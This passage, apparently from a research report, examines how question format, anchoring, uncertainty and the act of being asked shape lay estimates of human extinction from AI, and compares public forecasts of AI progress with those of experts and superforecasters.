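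The examples may also have taught people something. A graduate who has never thought about the chance of being killed by lightning may learn from the list that 1 in 20 is an enormous risk by comparison, and sincerely revise the first answer. Psychologists would not normally count that as a bias. But if people had learned from the examples, they would give much the same answer after reading a different list. Someone who would have said 1 in 10,000 after reading a list that ended at 1 in 1,000 was copying the scale of the examples and had not learned much about extinction.

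Finally, some people may have misread the format and typed a large X to mean a large danger. Researchers can check for this by restating each answer in words, for example, "That is less likely than being killed by lightning. Is that what you meant?" Misreading probably does not explain the result, because at least half the sample gave an X of 15 million or more, and that many people would not have misunderstood the question in the same way.

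### An experiment that would separate them

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to randomly assign people to versions of the question, changing one thing at a time. Two groups would get the institute's original versions, and two more would get the versions in the table below. The table shows what each main explanation predicts for extinction from any cause.

| Version of the question | If the examples were anchors | If the percentage scale was too cramped | If people say "tiny" in any units |
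|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-X format, with no example rarer than 1 in 100 | Close to 5% | Far below 5% | Far below 5% |
| Percentage, with an invitation to use as many decimal places as needed and no examples | Close to 5% | Far below 5% | Close to 5% |

Each explanation predicts a different pair of results. If more than one is partly right, the answers would fall somewhere in between, and the size of each drop would show how much each factor contributed. The institute's 912 graduates would have been enough for such an experiment, since four groups of 228 are plenty to detect a hundredfold difference.

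Another test would be to ask three groups for the chance as a number out of 100, 10,000 or a million, with a different scale for each group. People who believe the chance is 5% should answer 5, 500 or 50,000, depending on their group. If the typical answer is 5 in all three groups, people are picking a small number and ignoring the scale.

Researchers could also run a final check that doesn't require people to give a number. After people give an estimate in either format, researchers could ask them whether extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than tossing ten heads in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance and so lies between the two medians. People who meant 5% should say more likely, and people who meant 1 in 15 million should say less likely. If the groups given the two formats answered the comparison the same way despite such different estimates, the numbers would have come from the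 format.

After the tournament, the institute started a project on forecasting low probabilities, which researchers had barely studied. Until someone tests the 1-in-X format and the list of rare events separately, pollsters can't claim that using them together corrects the exaggeration in percentage answers, because it may only replace one bias with another.

### Ranges as hints

Answer boxes can anchor people too, because they show people numbers before they have chosen one, and many will assume the pollster chose the boxes to cover the sensible answers. Of the seven boxes Kestin and Soares used at the Harvard talk, one covered everything below 5%, and the other six covered 5% to 100%. A person with no figure in mind might infer that an answer below 5% is extreme and pick the second or third box to be safe. If the boxes had run from "less than 1 in a million" to "more than 10%", the same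 person might have settled on 1 in 1,000.

No experiment on AI risk has measured how large this effect is, though the graduates' answers suggest it could be very large. A pollster could measure it cheaply by giving each list to half of a sample and comparing the share of people in each half who chose a box below 5%. If the shares differed greatly, readers could learn little about the public from the level of risk reported with either list.

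A biased list of answer options distorts a comparison between two surveys that both use it less than it distorts the result of either one. If the options raise everyone's answers, they do so both before and after a talk, so a shift in the audience's answers can still reflect a real change in their views.

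## How accurate laypeople's estimates are where they can be checked

Researchers have checked laypeople's estimates of how many Americans die of various causes, what share of a country's population are immigrants, and how soon AI systems will reach certain milestones. They can't check a forecast of extinction this way, but they have tested whether people's answers about extinction are consistent with each other. These tests show what kinds of error to expect in extinction estimates, though not how far a particular estimate is from the truth.

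### Common and rare causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people in Oregon how common 41 causes of death were, from botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, to heart disease. They compared the answers with official statistics.

In one experiment, 74 people recruited through a student newspaper advertisement estimated how many Americans died of various causes in a year. Few people know such figures, so the researchers gave everyone one roughly correct number to start from. They told 40 people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 a year and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The table gives some of the results. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge answers.

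| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate, group given the motor vehicle figure | Average estimate, group given the electrocution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

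Both groups overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. The motor vehicle group's estimate for botulism was 190 times the true number, and its estimate for stroke was about a twentieth of the true number. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but in that group's estimates the ratio was 68.

People were better at putting causes of death in order. In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, saw 106 pairs of causes. They chose the likelier cause in each pair and estimated how many times likelier it was. They generally chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some bad mistakes. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, yet only 37% of the students chose it. Their estimates of the ratios were much less accurate.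 Almost all the students knew that motor vehicle accidents killed more people than diabetes, but their average estimate was 356 times as many, when the true ratio was 1.4.

Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) later asked laypeople how deadly various conditions were, using four mathematically equivalent response formats. The order of the conditions was similar in all four and fairly close to the order in public health statistics, but the numbers ranged from large overestimates to large underestimates depending on the format. Similarly, when the college graduates answered in percentages and then in the 1-in-X format, their estimates of the total risk fell sharply while AI's share of it stayed fairly steady. The evidence that rankings deserve more trust than numbers is firmer for causes of death than for AI, because researchers can check rankings of causes of death against actual death rates.

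The starting figure also affected the answers. The group given the larger number made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. According to the curve that best fitted its answers, this group overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated those that killed more. For the other group, the threshold was about 250. In a country of 205 million people, 800 deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 256,000, so the study does not show that people overestimate every risk that a pollster would call small. If people judge the risk of extinction in the same way, whether they overestimate it depends on its true size and on what the survey has shown them.

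Lichtenstein and her colleagues also found that people rated some causes of death, including floods, tornadoes and homicide, too high compared with others that were about as common, and rated others, including diabetes and asthma, too low. The researchers suspected that news coverage was the reason. In alternate months of 1975, the local newspaper reported 278 deaths from homicide and none from diabetes, which killed twice as many people as homicide did. The Technical University of Munich's *People don’t overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024) describes research by Thorsten Pachur that disputes this explanation. He found that deaths among people's own acquaintances shape their sense of risk more than the news does. People have no such deaths to draw on when they judge the risk of extinction, and almost everything they know about it comes from the media or from other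 people.

### Shrinking towards a middle value

People make similar errors when they guess the makeup of a population. Americans greatly overestimate how many people in their country are immigrants or Muslims and underestimate how many are white or Christian. Journalists and political scientists have often blamed prejudice or media coverage, but *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) offers an explanation that would apply to any subject.

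They start from two ideas about how people handle proportions. One is that people think in odds, which compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, and that they sense differences in odds on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds of a proportion p are:

ln(p / (1 − p))

The other idea is that people who are unsure combine their impression with what they would expect in a typical case. Landy and his colleagues give the example of someone who comes across three very tall trees of an unfamiliar species. It is reasonable to guess that the species is taller than most, but not as tall as those three, which may have been unusual. Applied to proportions, this gives:

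reported log-odds = γ × perceived log-odds + (1 − γ) × log-odds of the middle value

Here γ (gamma) is the weight, from 0 to 1, that people give to their own impression. The less sure they are, the smaller γ is, and the further their answer moves towards the middle value.

Suppose someone correctly senses that the chance of an event is 0.1%, the middle value is 50%, and γ is one half.

1. The odds of the event are 1 to 999, so the perceived log-odds are ln(1/999), or about −6.9.
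2. The log-odds of 50% are 0, so the reported log-odds are half of −6.9, or about −3.45.
3. Converting back to a probability gives e^(−3.45) / (1 + e^(−3.45)), or about 3%.

This person gives an answer 30 times too high despite having a perfectly accurate impression. The next table shows the answers that other impressions produce when γ is one half, first with a middle value of 50% and then with one of 1%.

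| Perceived chance | Reported chance, middle value 50% | Reported chance, middle value 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 25% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% |

A person who senses a 10% chance of extinction would overstate it in the middle column and understate it in the right-hand one. The theory therefore implies that people overstate the risk of extinction only if it seems smaller to them than the middle value.

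Landy and colleagues tested the model on two existing surveys. In one, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated seven proportions for their own country, such as the share of people over 65. In the other, people in 20 European countries estimated the share of their country's residents born abroad. The average answers were wrong in the predicted direction for 95 of the 98 proportions in the first survey and for 19 of 20 in the second. In the first survey, the answers typically differed from the truth by 17 percentage points but from the model's predictions by only 6. In the second, the differences were 9 and 5 points. In all 14 countries of the first survey, the average answer overestimated the immigrant population, in one country by a factor of eight. Yet most of those estimates were lower than the model predicted for groups of that size, which counts against the idea that fear of immigrants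 caused the exaggeration.

Part of the improvement was inevitable, because the researchers chose the values of γ and the middle that best fitted the same answers. But they adjusted only a few values to fit 98 averages, so the fit is still impressive. Of two later papers, *The psychophysics of society* reports that the same explanation accounts for most of the error in individuals' estimates as well as in averages, and *Quirks of cognition* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Americans' overestimates of several minority groups.

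A high answer in a poll on AI may therefore reflect uncertainty more than alarm. Suppose two people both have the impression that extinction is very unlikely, but one is much less sure. If uncertainty pulls estimates toward a middle value of 50%, the less sure person will report a higher probability. That answer may resemble a "50" that means "no idea", but the person's estimate has moved only part of the way to 50%.

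Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of the impression behind a reported answer. With a middle value of 50%, a reported 5% becomes about 0.3% if γ is 0.5, and about 1.5% if γ is 0.7. A pollster could estimate γ and the middle value by asking the same respondents about proportions with known answers. But the causes-of-death study suggests that the middle value shifts with the examples people have just seen, so values measured with questions about immigration might not apply to extinction. Even the corrected figure would be only an impression. People can form a fairly accurate sense of how common immigrants and old people are because they meet them every day, but they can't observe how often AI destroys civilisations.

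### Forecasts about AI that have come due

Forecasts of AI progress are closer to the subject, and some can already be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Its public group consists largely of especially engaged people from earlier studies, and their answers are weighted to match the US population.

In spring 2026, the panel forecast a measure published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task an AI system can complete at a chosen success rate, in this case 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the three groups' median answers.

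| Group | Longest task length reached by the end of 2026 | Year in which AI reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the whole year. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were still slightly above the new record, but there were more than seven months left for the record to pass them. Some people may have answered after hearing the news.

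The three groups barely differed on the first question but differed much more on the second, which nobody can score yet. After the Mythos result, the record needed to double about 1.4 more times to reach 8 hours, and it had just doubled during a three-week survey. The public's median estimate for reaching 8 hours was 2037, which looks slow, although progress can stall.

Professional forecasters have made the same mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters forecast AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*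 lists the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less in 2024 than it did, and direct air capture to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide as it did. Adjusting their forecasts on the assumption that all technology arrives sooner than people think would have made those two less accurate.

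The public's slow timelines alone are a weak reason to dismiss its views, since the experts missed too. But the public did much worse overall on the tournament's short-run questions. The institute compared the participants with a sample of the educated public on the 38 questions with known outcomes, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

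The public may have been less accurate partly because they put in less effort than tournament participants, who spent months on the questions and had incentives to be accurate. The public's estimates may also have shrunk towards middling probabilities, which reduced accuracy because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A simple rule predicting no change was at least as accurate as the typical individual participant.

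Someone who expects AI to improve slowly should, if consistent, think it's less likely to kill everyone soon, but someone who shrinks a tiny probability towards 50% will report too high a number. These errors bias estimates of extinction risk in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

The institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risks. The participants were fairly similar in accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the views of much less accurate people are equally credible. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Researchers could therefore learn little from the short-run questions about whether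 the more or less worried participants were right about the long run.

### Fifty years, a hundred years, five hundred years

Researchers can check whether a person's extinction estimates are coherent by asking about several periods, because extinction can't be less likely over a longer period than over a shorter one within it. The 2018 survey of 395 Americans, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, asked each person about three periods in random order.

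| | Next 50 years | Next 100 years | Next 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share who answered 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Share who answered 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

Estimates were higher for longer periods on every measure, so respondents as a group paid attention to the length of time. Some individuals could still have been inconsistent, giving a lower figure for 500 years than for 50, without reversing the overall pattern.

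A harder test is to treat the medians as one person's answers. That person thinks humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the next 50 years and a 95% chance of surviving the next 100. If humanity survives the first 50 years, its chance of extinction in the second 50 is then 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 4%. The same calculation for the remaining 400 years gives about 2% for each half-century. The risk per half-century would therefore quadruple after 2068 and later fall by half.

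The bulge could reflect what people believe. One reader of the survey wondered whether discussions of climate change, which often look 50 to 100 years ahead, had influenced them. But it may also come from people choosing round numbers. People who feel that 100 years is more dangerous than 50 can raise their answer from 1% to 5% without working out what that implies. If the risk per year were constant, 1% over 50 years would imply about 2% over 100 years and just under 10% over 500.

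Asking each person all three questions also makes it easier to give consistent answers, since someone who has just typed 5% for 100 years knows that the answer for 500 years should be higher. A stricter test would compare only each person's first answer, given before they had seen another period. If people asked first about 500 years gave much the same figure as those asked first about 50, the estimates would reflect a general feeling about extinction and have little to do with time. A reader suggested this analysis, and the survey's random question order makes it possible, but the published results don't include it.

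Respondents were fairly confident in their answers, with a median of 80 for the 50-year estimate and 57 for the 500-year one on a scale from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). Yet about 49 of them volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Another reader suggested that both could be true if a person is sure that extinction is very unlikely and types 1% because it is near the bottom of the scale. That person might be just as confident after typing one in a million, because they are sure of "very unlikely" and not of the exact number.

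### Asking the same person twice

No published study seems to have tested whether laypeople give the same extinction estimate when asked again a few weeks later. The Forecasting Research Institute's second survey of college graduates changed the response format, so any difference in estimates between the two surveys could come from the new format or from people answering inconsistently.

The nearest available data on AI come from the institute's panel, which answered a question about AI's impact in summer 2025 and again nine months later. Panelists gave the probability that by 2040 AI would reach each level of a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average level changed by no more than one point for 74%, rose by more than that for 15% and fell by more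 than that for 11%.

This is a loose standard of stability, because one point on the scale is the difference between electricity and agriculture. Some of the changes were probably sensible responses to nine months of AI progress. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, though individual changes may have cancelled out. The question was about how important AI will be, and people's views on that may be much firmer than their estimates of the chance of extinction.

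Two surveys that the researcher Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 are more worrying. Both asked, in the same words, how likely human extinction was within 50 years, and each recruited a different group of more than 200 people from the same website. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a median of 1% in one survey and 0.00001% in the other, although it gives the lower figure as 0.0001% elsewhere. Greenberg offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. If about half of people choose one of those six and the rest choose 1% or more, a slight difference between two samples can move the median from one group of answers to the other. The median may then change by a factor of thousands even though the mix of opinions is almost the same. Pollsters could avoid most of this problem by publishing the full spread of answers.

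### An hour of training

Some of these errors might disappear if people learned more about probability, but telling people about the errors doesn't seem to be enough. In the last of their five experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues explained the biases to participants and asked them to avoid these mistakes, but the participants' estimates of deaths did not improve.

Teaching people a method works better. During a geopolitical forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers made the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues studied, randomly assigned some of those volunteers to training that took no more than an hour. They learned to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent evidence, revise their forecasts as news arrived and watch for common biases. Their Brier scores were better than untrained volunteers' by 10% in the first year, 12% in the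 second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. A different course, on imagining possible scenarios, improved scores by 11% in the first year.

Random assignment over four years makes this strong evidence that the training worked, but the gain was small. For an event that happens, a 10% better Brier score is roughly equivalent to raising the forecast from 55% to 57%. By comparison, the format of a question can change extinction estimates by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

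The volunteers were also unlike the people in a typical poll. In the last two years of the study, about 83% were men and two-thirds said they had finished some graduate education. The researchers included only those who forecast more than 30 questions in a year. Unlike poll respondents, who answer once and never get a score, participants could see their scores and update their forecasts. In the first year, part of the benefit of training came from trained people updating more often.

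In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles from their training they had used, and those who said they had compared an event with similar past events were the most accurate. Their reports don't prove that the comparisons made them more accurate. If the comparisons did help, training would help least on a question such as extinction from AI, for which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no suitable group of past events exists.

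A pollster who trained respondents would also be measuring what people think after a lesson in probability, which the rest of the public hasn't had. The answers could still be useful, as long as the pollster didn't present them as current public opinion.

### What averaging can fix

Polls average many people's estimates, which cancels individual errors but not shared ones. If everyone's answers share an average error b, and individual answers scatter around their average with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the average of n independent answers is:

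b² + s²/n

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1%, but people's estimates average 3.1% because they shrink towards 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The shared error is 3 points. One person's estimate has an expected squared error of 3² + 5² = 34, which is a typical error of 5.8 points. Averaging 1,000 people's estimates reduces the expected squared error to 3² + 5²/1,000 = 9.025, which is a typical error of 3 points. The average has almost no scatter left but is still about 30 times too high.

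The population survey in 14 countries shows this with real answers. The national samples averaged about 800 people, yet almost all the national averages were off in the predicted direction, and larger samples would not have corrected this.

In the institute's tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, probably because many of the participants' mistakes were different and partly cancelled out. Combining forecasts did less to correct the mistakes they shared. Experts gave gold at the Mathematical Olympiad an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so any average of the two figures would also have been low.

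The public's combined answers can be reasonable on ordinary short-run questions, but they are no longer hard to beat. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the public's median ranked 22nd in October 2025 on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard of people and AI systems. Several AI systems had overtaken it, though superforecasters remained ahead of every AI system.

Nobody can measure the shared error in estimates of extinction risk, so a pollster can't subtract it. The margin of error reported with most polls doesn't include it either. That margin covers only chance variation in who is chosen to respond, so a poll of 10,000 people would have a smaller margin than a poll of 1,000 even if both averages were wrong by the same amount.

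## What being asked for a probability does to the person asked

Putting a number on the chance of extinction from AI may lead people to listen more closely to what they hear about the subject next, to think the danger is larger than they did before, or to behave differently the following week. Campaigners who open a conversation by asking for a number may want these effects, but they make it harder for pollsters to record the opinions people already have.

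Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing people randomly assigned to give a probability of AI catastrophe with people who were not asked for one. The evidence comes from studies of other subjects, including geography, election results, blood donation and flossing.

### Guessing before seeing the answer

Teachers often ask pupils to predict what will happen in an experiment before showing them. Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge (2018), in *When generating a prediction boosts learning*, tested whether the prediction itself helps people learn. They asked 36 students in Frankfurt to rank two sets of 12 European countries by population. The students then saw 40 pairs of countries from each set. For one set, they said which country they thought had more people before seeing the populations. For the other, they saw the populations first and then said what they would have expected. Afterwards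 they ranked the countries again.

Students' average error fell from 2.33 places in the ranking to 0.90 when they guessed before seeing the answer, and from 2.12 to 1.11 when they saw the answer first. The improvement was 0.42 places larger when they guessed first, or about half a standard deviation. The benefit probably came from guessing first, because the students thought about the same question both times and had more than twice as long to study the correct figures when they guessed afterwards.

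The researchers also filmed the students' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened more at unexpected populations than at expected ones, but only when the students had guessed first. Students with a stronger pupil response tended to learn more (the correlation was 0.34, a rough estimate in a group this small).

In a second task, the students tried to remember the results of German football matches. Guessing first made no difference to their memory overall, but it helped them remember results that contradicted their expectations. It had no detectable effect on their memory of results they had expected. The researchers concluded that guessing helps because it lets people be surprised when they are wrong.

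Surprise doesn't always lead to learning. *Being proven wrong elicits learning in children* (Brod, Breitwieser and colleagues) found that children's pupils also widened when their predictions failed, but only children with better inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a first response, learned from those mistakes. Guessing may also help without surprise. *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning* (Brod and Breitwieser, 2019) mentions that it can make people curious about the answer and makes them search their memory for related facts.

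### Drawing a prediction on a chart

Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017), in *Explaining the Gap*, tested predictions about numbers that people might see in a newspaper. They showed 378 people recruited online the percentage of Black, white and Hispanic voters in two US states who had voted Republican in 2008, at two income levels, either on a chart or as text. Before seeing all the figures, some participants predicted the missing ones, with the chart groups placing points on the chart, and then saw their predictions beside the real data. After a three-minute puzzle, everyone tried to recall all 12 percentages.

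The table shows how many percentage points smaller the average recall error was than among people who had only looked at the figures in the same form.

| What people did | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the figures | 2.3 | No detectable gain |
| Predicted, then received feedback on their errors | 3.5 | Not tested |
| Predicted, then explained the gap in writing | 4.1 | No detectable gain |
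| Explained the figures in writing, without predicting | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Making a prediction on a chart helped, perhaps because people could see how far off they had been. But writing an explanation helped about as much, and it also worked with text. So an interviewer may get people to think as hard by asking "Why do you think that?" as by asking for a number.

The benefit also depended on what people already knew. When Kim and colleagues repeated the chart versions with unfamiliar data on blood sugar in mice, predicting alone had no detectable effect, but predicting with feedback or an explanation still reduced errors by about 1.3 units. With familiar data on the calories in fast food, none of the techniques helped. Most people know little about the chance of extinction from AI, so the mouse data may be the closer comparison.

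### When the answer changes an opinion

The psychologists Michael Ranney and Edward Munnich have studied what happens when people estimate a politically important number and then learn the true one. In one experiment, Garcia de Osuna, Ranney and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, Berkeley, to estimate the US rate of legal abortions and say what they would like it to be. The true rate surprised most of them, and they typically changed their preferred rate after learning it. In another experiment, Ranney asked people to repeat their estimates a day after learning the correct figures. People's surprise at a figure and their sense of remembering it both predicted how much their estimates improved.

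These results suggest that learning a surprising figure can change people's preferences as well as their knowledge. The abortion study can't show how much the initial estimate contributed, because all 92 students made one. They might have changed their preferences just as much if someone had told them the true rate without first asking for an estimate.

All this research also depended on giving people a correct answer, and nobody can give one to a person who has just put the chance of extinction at 3%. A speaker could still ask an audience to guess something checkable, such as the length of the longest software task AI can now complete, and then reveal the figure. If the findings carry over, people who guessed badly should remember the figure better than people who only heard it. They could remember it without accepting the speaker's view of extinction.

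### The "Heisenberg effect"

Asking about a tiny risk may also make it seem larger. The Forecasting Research Institute (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually underweight very unlikely events or treat their probability as zero, but overweight them when asked to think about them. It calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physicist popularly associated with the idea that measuring something disturbs it.

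Suppose someone never thinks about extinction from AI and lives as if the chance were zero, then tells a pollster it is 5%. If the institute is right, that answer may be both too high an estimate and a poor guide to how the person thought about the risk before being asked.

The institute offers no experiment of its own on this effect. It cites a 1979 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people choose between gambles with known odds. Participants often preferred a very small chance of a large prize to a sure payment equal to the gamble's average value. People can do this while knowing exactly how small the chance is, so the finding concerns how much weight they give a probability when deciding. It doesn't show that they overestimate the probability, or that a pollster's question moves people from ignoring a risk to exaggerating it.

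The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters could judge tiny probabilities consistently, and whether they could estimate them accurately in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. Researchers could also use a simulation to test the Heisenberg effect. They could give two groups the same information, ask only one of them to estimate the chance of a rare disaster, and compare how much each group pays to insure against it. If the group that made an estimate pays more, the question has made the risk seem larger to them.

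Stan Pinsent, a reader of the institute's post, guessed that people would say 0.001% when they meant 0.000001% far more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about events as unlikely as the second. That would make answers too high even if the question didn't change what people believed.

### Why naming a cause can raise the number

Support theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives a more detailed account of how a question can inflate an estimate. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can lead to different judgements. Each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person at that moment. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

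P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative. If A can happen in two ways, A1 and A2, then naming them separately usually increases the total support:

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

People may overlook some of the ways an event could happen until someone mentions them, and a named cause is easier to picture than an unnamed one. In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, the probabilities people gave separately for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes of death added up to more than the probability that others gave for natural causes as a whole.

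The next table applies the theory to a respondent with invented levels of support. Each row is a separate question about the main cause of human extinction by 2100. Only one cause can be the main one, so the last four answers should add up to the first.

| Cause in the question | Support for extinction from this cause | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 3 | 97 | 3% |
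| AI | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| A pandemic | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| Anything else | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The four parts add up to 7%, more than twice the 3% for the whole. In the original version of the theory, a single question about extinction "from AI, nuclear war, a pandemic or anything else" would have a total support of 7, so the answer would be 7/(7 + 97), or about 6.7%, although the question covers the same event as one about extinction from any cause.

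A pollster who asked this person only about AI and extinction in general would conclude that AI made up two-thirds of the danger. If the pollster had asked about nuclear war instead of AI, nuclear war would have appeared to make up two-thirds. Naming AI separately may similarly have inflated its share of the total risk in the institute's survey of college graduates.

Support theory can also explain why people rate a war in one specific year as more likely than a war in any of three years, and why AI researchers' median estimate was higher for disaster from a failure to control AI than for disaster from AI advances of any kind. A specific year or failure may be easier to imagine.

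According to the theory, details about how people might survive should increase the support for survival, so not every question about extinction will inflate estimates of the risk. A question that mentioned governments stepping in, companies finding a technical fix and AI progress stalling should get lower estimates than one that listed ways AI could kill everyone. Pollsters could test this by giving each version to half of a sample.

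Breaking a risk into steps can also push an estimate down. Vasco Grilo, another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post, pointed out that its tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to 5,000. That requires the loss of about 99.99994% of humanity, and he suspected that many forecasters were picturing something less complete. He suggested splitting the question into several, and guessed that the estimates would then be much lower. Suppose someone gives these answers, each of which assumes that the previous step has happened:

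- 50% that AI becomes much more capable than humans
- 20% that humans lose control of it
- 10% that it then kills most people
- 5% that fewer than 5,000 survive.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.05%. The same person might have said 2% if asked directly. The smaller figure isn't necessarily better, because the person may have forgotten routes to extinction that skip a step, such as people deliberately using AI to kill. A questioner who splits the event into causes tends to get a higher total than one who splits it into steps.

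Support theory explains the answer people give at the moment they are asked, but it doesn't predict whether the scenarios that the question brings to mind will stay with them afterward.

### What people do afterwards

Psychologists have run many experiments on whether asking people about a behaviour changes what they later do. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) traces this research to a 1980 study by Steven Sherman. In that study, 31% of people who had predicted whether they would do something socially desirable later reported doing it, compared with 4% of people who hadn't made a prediction. For something undesirable, the figures were 40% and 68%.

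Later studies found much smaller effects. Wilding and her colleagues combined 94 tests with 116,087 participants. They measured, in standard deviations, the difference between people who had answered questions and people who had not. The last column of the table roughly converts each result into the percentage of people who would do something after being asked about it, assuming that half would do it without being asked.

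| Tests included | Number of tests | Average effect | Share who act after being asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94 | 0.14 | 56% |
| All, plus an estimate of the missing ones | 114 | 0.08 | 53% |
| High or unclear risk of bias | 67 | 0.20 | 58% |
| Low risk of bias | 27 | 0.07 | 53% |
| Solomon four-group design | 8 | 0.02 | 51% |

The second row corrects for publication bias. Small studies are easier to publish when they find large effects, so the published average may be too high. The least precise studies in the review tended to have the largest effects, a common sign of this bias. A standard method estimated that 20 tests were missing, and adding them cut the average effect by almost half. The eight tests that used the Solomon design, which compares four randomly assigned groups, had an average effect close to zero, but with so few tests the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from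 −0.13 to 0.17.

Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*, found a larger average effect across 104 studies. The correlation was 0.137, equivalent to about 0.28 standard deviations, which is twice the average that Wilding and her colleagues found. One possible reason is that Spangenberg's team counted stated intentions and signed pledges as outcomes, while Wilding's required a measure of behaviour. The effect was also larger when people reported their own behaviour (a correlation of 0.175) than when researchers observed it (0.116), so some participants may have changed their answers more than their behaviour.

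The two reviews disagree about the effect of asking questions in person, which matters to anyone interviewing strangers in the street. Wilding and colleagues found the largest effect for face-to-face questions, at 0.23. Spangenberg and colleagues found that face-to-face interviews made people less likely to do what the interviewer had asked about, but they had only five such studies, three of them from one article. The reviews probably also classified studies differently, since Wilding and colleagues counted 42 face-to-face tests.

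The effect is easy to exaggerate. In seven of the studies, it was 0.08 when the analysis included everyone who was sent a questionnaire, and 0.42 when it included only those who returned it. People who return a questionnaire about blood donation are probably already keener on giving blood. Similarly, people who answer a survey about AI risk may later write to politicians more often than people who ignore it, even if the survey changed nobody's mind.

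### From flossing to extinction

Nearly all these studies asked people about their own behaviour. Someone who predicts that they will floss can do so that night, but estimating a 10% chance of extinction involves no prediction about one's own actions. Both reviews found the largest effects for questions that asked people to predict what they would do, so "Will you contact your representative about AI?" is more likely to change behaviour than "How likely is extinction?"

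Even a question about political action may have little effect. In the eight tests on voting, Wilding and colleagues found an average effect of 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The largest effect, 0.61, was for flossing, but came from only three tests.

Researchers also disagree about why the effect occurs. One explanation is that a question brings a person's attitude to mind, which then guides what they do. In some studies, questions made people with favourable attitudes more likely to act and people with unfavourable attitudes less likely. A question about extinction might make worried people more active and dismissive people more dismissive. Opinions could then move further apart without changing the average, so researchers should check the spread of answers as well.

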